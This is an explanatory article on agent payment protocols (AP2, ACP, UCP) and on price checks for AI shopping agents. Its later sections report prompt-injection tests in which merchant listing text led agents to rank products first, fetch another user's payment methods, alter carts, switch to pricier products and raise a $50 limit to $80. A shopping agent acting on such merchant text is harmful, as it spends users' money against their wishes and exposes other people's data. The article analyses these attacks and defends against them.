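A checkout interface gives a price closer to the final charge. The agent's software requests a checkout session from the merchant's server, which returns the items, taxes and total as labelled numbers. The software therefore doesn't have to guess what each number means, as a parser does with a screenshot. In an example from UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, two $25 widgets have a subtotal of $50 and a total of $54 after tax. With a $50 limit, this purchase would pass a check on the subtotal but fail one on the total.

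The total can change before payment. OpenAI asks merchants to test that the total updates when the buyer picks another shipping option, and Adyen, another payment company, offers an optional request that returns the current total. A careful implementation would make that request just before payment. The specifications and guides give no error rates for feeds or checkout totals.

A signed cart is a checkout that the merchant has digitally signed. The signature proves which key signed the cart and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the price is fair or that the user wanted the product.

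### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed permissions to buy or pay for something. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a $199 pair of sneakers that an agent buys under a $200 limit while the user is away.

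1. The user approves the limits. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, and a trusted screen that runs no language model displays them. One lists the acceptable product, quantity and merchant. The other names the payee and allows a payment of 0 to 20,000 cents. Both expire after an hour and work only with this agent's key.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains one pair of sneakers and a total of $199.
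3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this particular purchase. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the signed checkout, so nobody can reuse the payment permission for a different cart.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, compares the amount with the limit. Since 19,900 lies between 0 and 20,000 and the currency matches, it issues a payment token. The card network may make the same comparison.
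5. The merchant compares the cart with the permitted products, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the trusted screen shows the finished checkout instead, and the user approves that exact purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all of these comparisons, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere. Having the credential provider compare the amount is a strong design because neither the agent nor the merchant has to be trusted with it. The product comparison is weaker because the merchant performs it and may profit from ignoring an extra item. The payment mandate gives the credential provider the amount and the payee, but no list of goods.

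Amounts sent as data can still be misread if their units are inconsistent. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits in cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. The sample checkout also lists the sneakers at 199.0, while the payment mandate lists them at 19900. A developer who mixed up the units would be wrong by a factor of 100, as an OCR engine is when it misses the decimal point in "$49.99".

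In a dispute, an investigator could recompute the hashes and establish which limits the user approved, which cart the merchant signed and whether each company accepted the transaction. The records would not show which other products the agent considered or what it read in the merchant's description. AP2 leaves the rules for keeping the evidence and settling disputes to others.

### The two commerce protocols

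According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, Stripe created ACP with OpenAI and Meta. xpay's third-party guide, *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, dates the protocol's stable revision to 17 April 2026. ACP limits the charge through a payment token that, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, works once and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. If a merchant displayed $49 and then tried to charge $499, the charge should therefore fail.

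However, OpenAI's *Key concepts* bases the token's maximum on what the user has selected to buy in ChatGPT, not on a budget mentioned earlier in the conversation. If a misled agent recommends a $499 coffee machine and the user selects it without noticing the price, the token will presumably allow $499.

Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 in *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026). UCP covers the whole purchase and can use AP2 for authorisation. In the version dated 25 August 2026, its *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete the purchase by hand on a trusted page unless the merchant and the shopping platform both support the AP2 extension. With the extension, the merchant signs the price and the list of items, and the platform must verify the signature before showing them to the user. Neither side may return to an unsigned checkout during the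 session, so an attacker can't simply persuade one of them to drop the protection.

UCP and ACP both take the total from the merchant. UCP's signature proves what the merchant offered, and ACP's token sets a cap that the merchant cannot raise.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

The first published attack tests on AP2 were small. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 version 0.1 and gave it one task, finding basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in ten of ten trials, compared with none of ten without it. In another test, a malicious user obtained someone else's data in two of ten trials. The 95% interval for that rate is about 6% to 51%.

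In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on AP2's unmodified version 0.2 sample system. Their attacker was a merchant who controlled the text and order of its own listings and the contents of any cart it signed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, instructions in the listing text made the agent look up another user's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials and produce an altered cart in 56% of 50. The researchers reached these rates by rewording the attacks over three rounds, starting from 32% and 14%.

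A third attack put a false claim in the listing instead of an instruction, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent switched to the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The rate was 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. The resulting cart accurately listed a real product at its displayed price, and an OCR engine would have read that price correctly too.

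AP2's sample agent for users who are present left its list of limits empty. The design fails open because AP2's software finds no violation in an empty list. The other sample agent does set a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two rules to successful attacks from 27 models.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Successful attacks | Result of AP2's rules |
|---|---|---|
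| Payment goes to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejects all |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the original price rejects all |
| Cart gains an item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum accepts all |
| Agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejects all, a generous one does not |

The results support a price limit as a defence against overspending, because the software rejected every charge above a tight maximum. They also show that a limit misses an added item when the total is correct, and an OCR check would miss it too. AP2 has a separate rule requiring line-item quantities to match exactly, which should reject the extra item, but this test did not include that rule.

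Louck and colleagues propose recording each product and price when the shop displays them, then comparing the signed cart with that record. The comparison catches the added item, and they report no false alarms. But it accepted all 68 carts from successful product-switching attacks because those carts matched the listing.

An attacker may also change the limit instead of the price. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its text that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent writes $80 into the payment mandate. The approval screen presents the extra $30 as room for checkout costs. The user accepts, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera, with every signature valid.

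This attack needs an inattentive user and an agent whose consent rules have already become too lax, and the researchers give no success rate. Still, it applies to any price check that gets its limit from the agent. If the agent passed an OCR check a limit of $80 instead of the user's $50, the check would read an $80 price correctly and approve it. Ordinary code should store the user's limit before the agent reads any merchant's text.

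Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk. They tested on a system they built because they found no complete public deployment. All of these attack rates therefore come from test systems, and the rate of wrong purchases among real AP2 customers is unknown.

### Looking for another source

Qian and Kang suggest dynamic verification, in which an agent looks for more evidence when what it sees conflicts with the text. If the OCR engine reads $49 but the checkout session returns $499, the software could request the session again, open the product page or ask the user, and buy only after resolving the conflict. Qian and Kang did not test the idea, so its error rate is unknown.

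A second source for the price helps only if the attacker doesn't control it. A merchant can put the same false price in its page, feed and checkout session, so a match between the three doesn't confirm the price. A credential provider's record of the amount it will release is more useful. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should choose the source, because a misled agent might pick one that the merchant recommends.

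There may also be no conflict to notice. In the product-switching attack, the listing, the cart and the charge all agreed. Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to the false claim by checking availability with the merchant, which resembles dynamic verification, but a dishonest merchant could repeat the claim. The model also resisted by rejecting the unfamiliar brand or suggesting a third product, so its 1.2% rate does not measure the benefit of checking.

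### Asking the user before payment

User confirmation can catch a wrong product even when every number is right. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that requires user confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. The rule would have flagged all 68 switched products, but this was almost guaranteed because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. It would miss an attack that first removed the cheaper product from the catalogue.

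On 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule triggered a question for all 16 without a stated budget and none of the eight with one. The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic, because the rule allows any price within the budget. For example, switching from a $30 coffee machine to a $48 one under a $50 limit would apparently trigger no question.

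The experiment counted questions but not people's answers, so it does not show how many users would have stopped the purchase. A user can still approve a bad purchase, such as the $80 camera, when the screen describes it badly. Aviv and colleagues recommend showing the exact maximum and stating clearly when the payment can go to any payee. For a shopping agent, the screen should probably also show the product, the seller and the user's original request.

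### When OCR still adds something

Some phone applications and remote desktops provide only an image of the screen, and many merchants may not support any of these protocols. OCR may then be the only automatic way to read the price independently of the agent. Where available, a payment token capped at $50 would be safer, because it would stop a $499 charge whatever the screen displayed.

A scanned invoice is also only pixels, and the supplier controls all of them. But the buyer may have a purchase order or an earlier quote that the supplier cannot change afterwards. Comparing the OCR reading with that record is a much stronger check than comparing two numbers on the same invoice.

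OCR can also compare what the user sees with what the merchant will charge. The plain OCR check failed against a page that displays one price and submits another. If the software also has the checkout total, it can require two conditions:

checkout total ≤ user's limit, and OCR reading = checkout total

The first condition does not use OCR, so fooling the engine cannot win approval for a total above the limit. The second checks for a false display. Suppose a page shows $29 but the checkout total is $49, and the limit is $50. A plain OCR check would accept any reading below the limit. To pass the second condition, the attacker would have to make the engine read "$29" as exactly $49.

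The same comparison could reveal an approval screen that differs from the signed mandate. Aviv and colleagues list this threat but did not test OCR against it. The OCR engine should read the final checkout screen, because a product page that leaves out tax would cause false alarms on many honest purchases.
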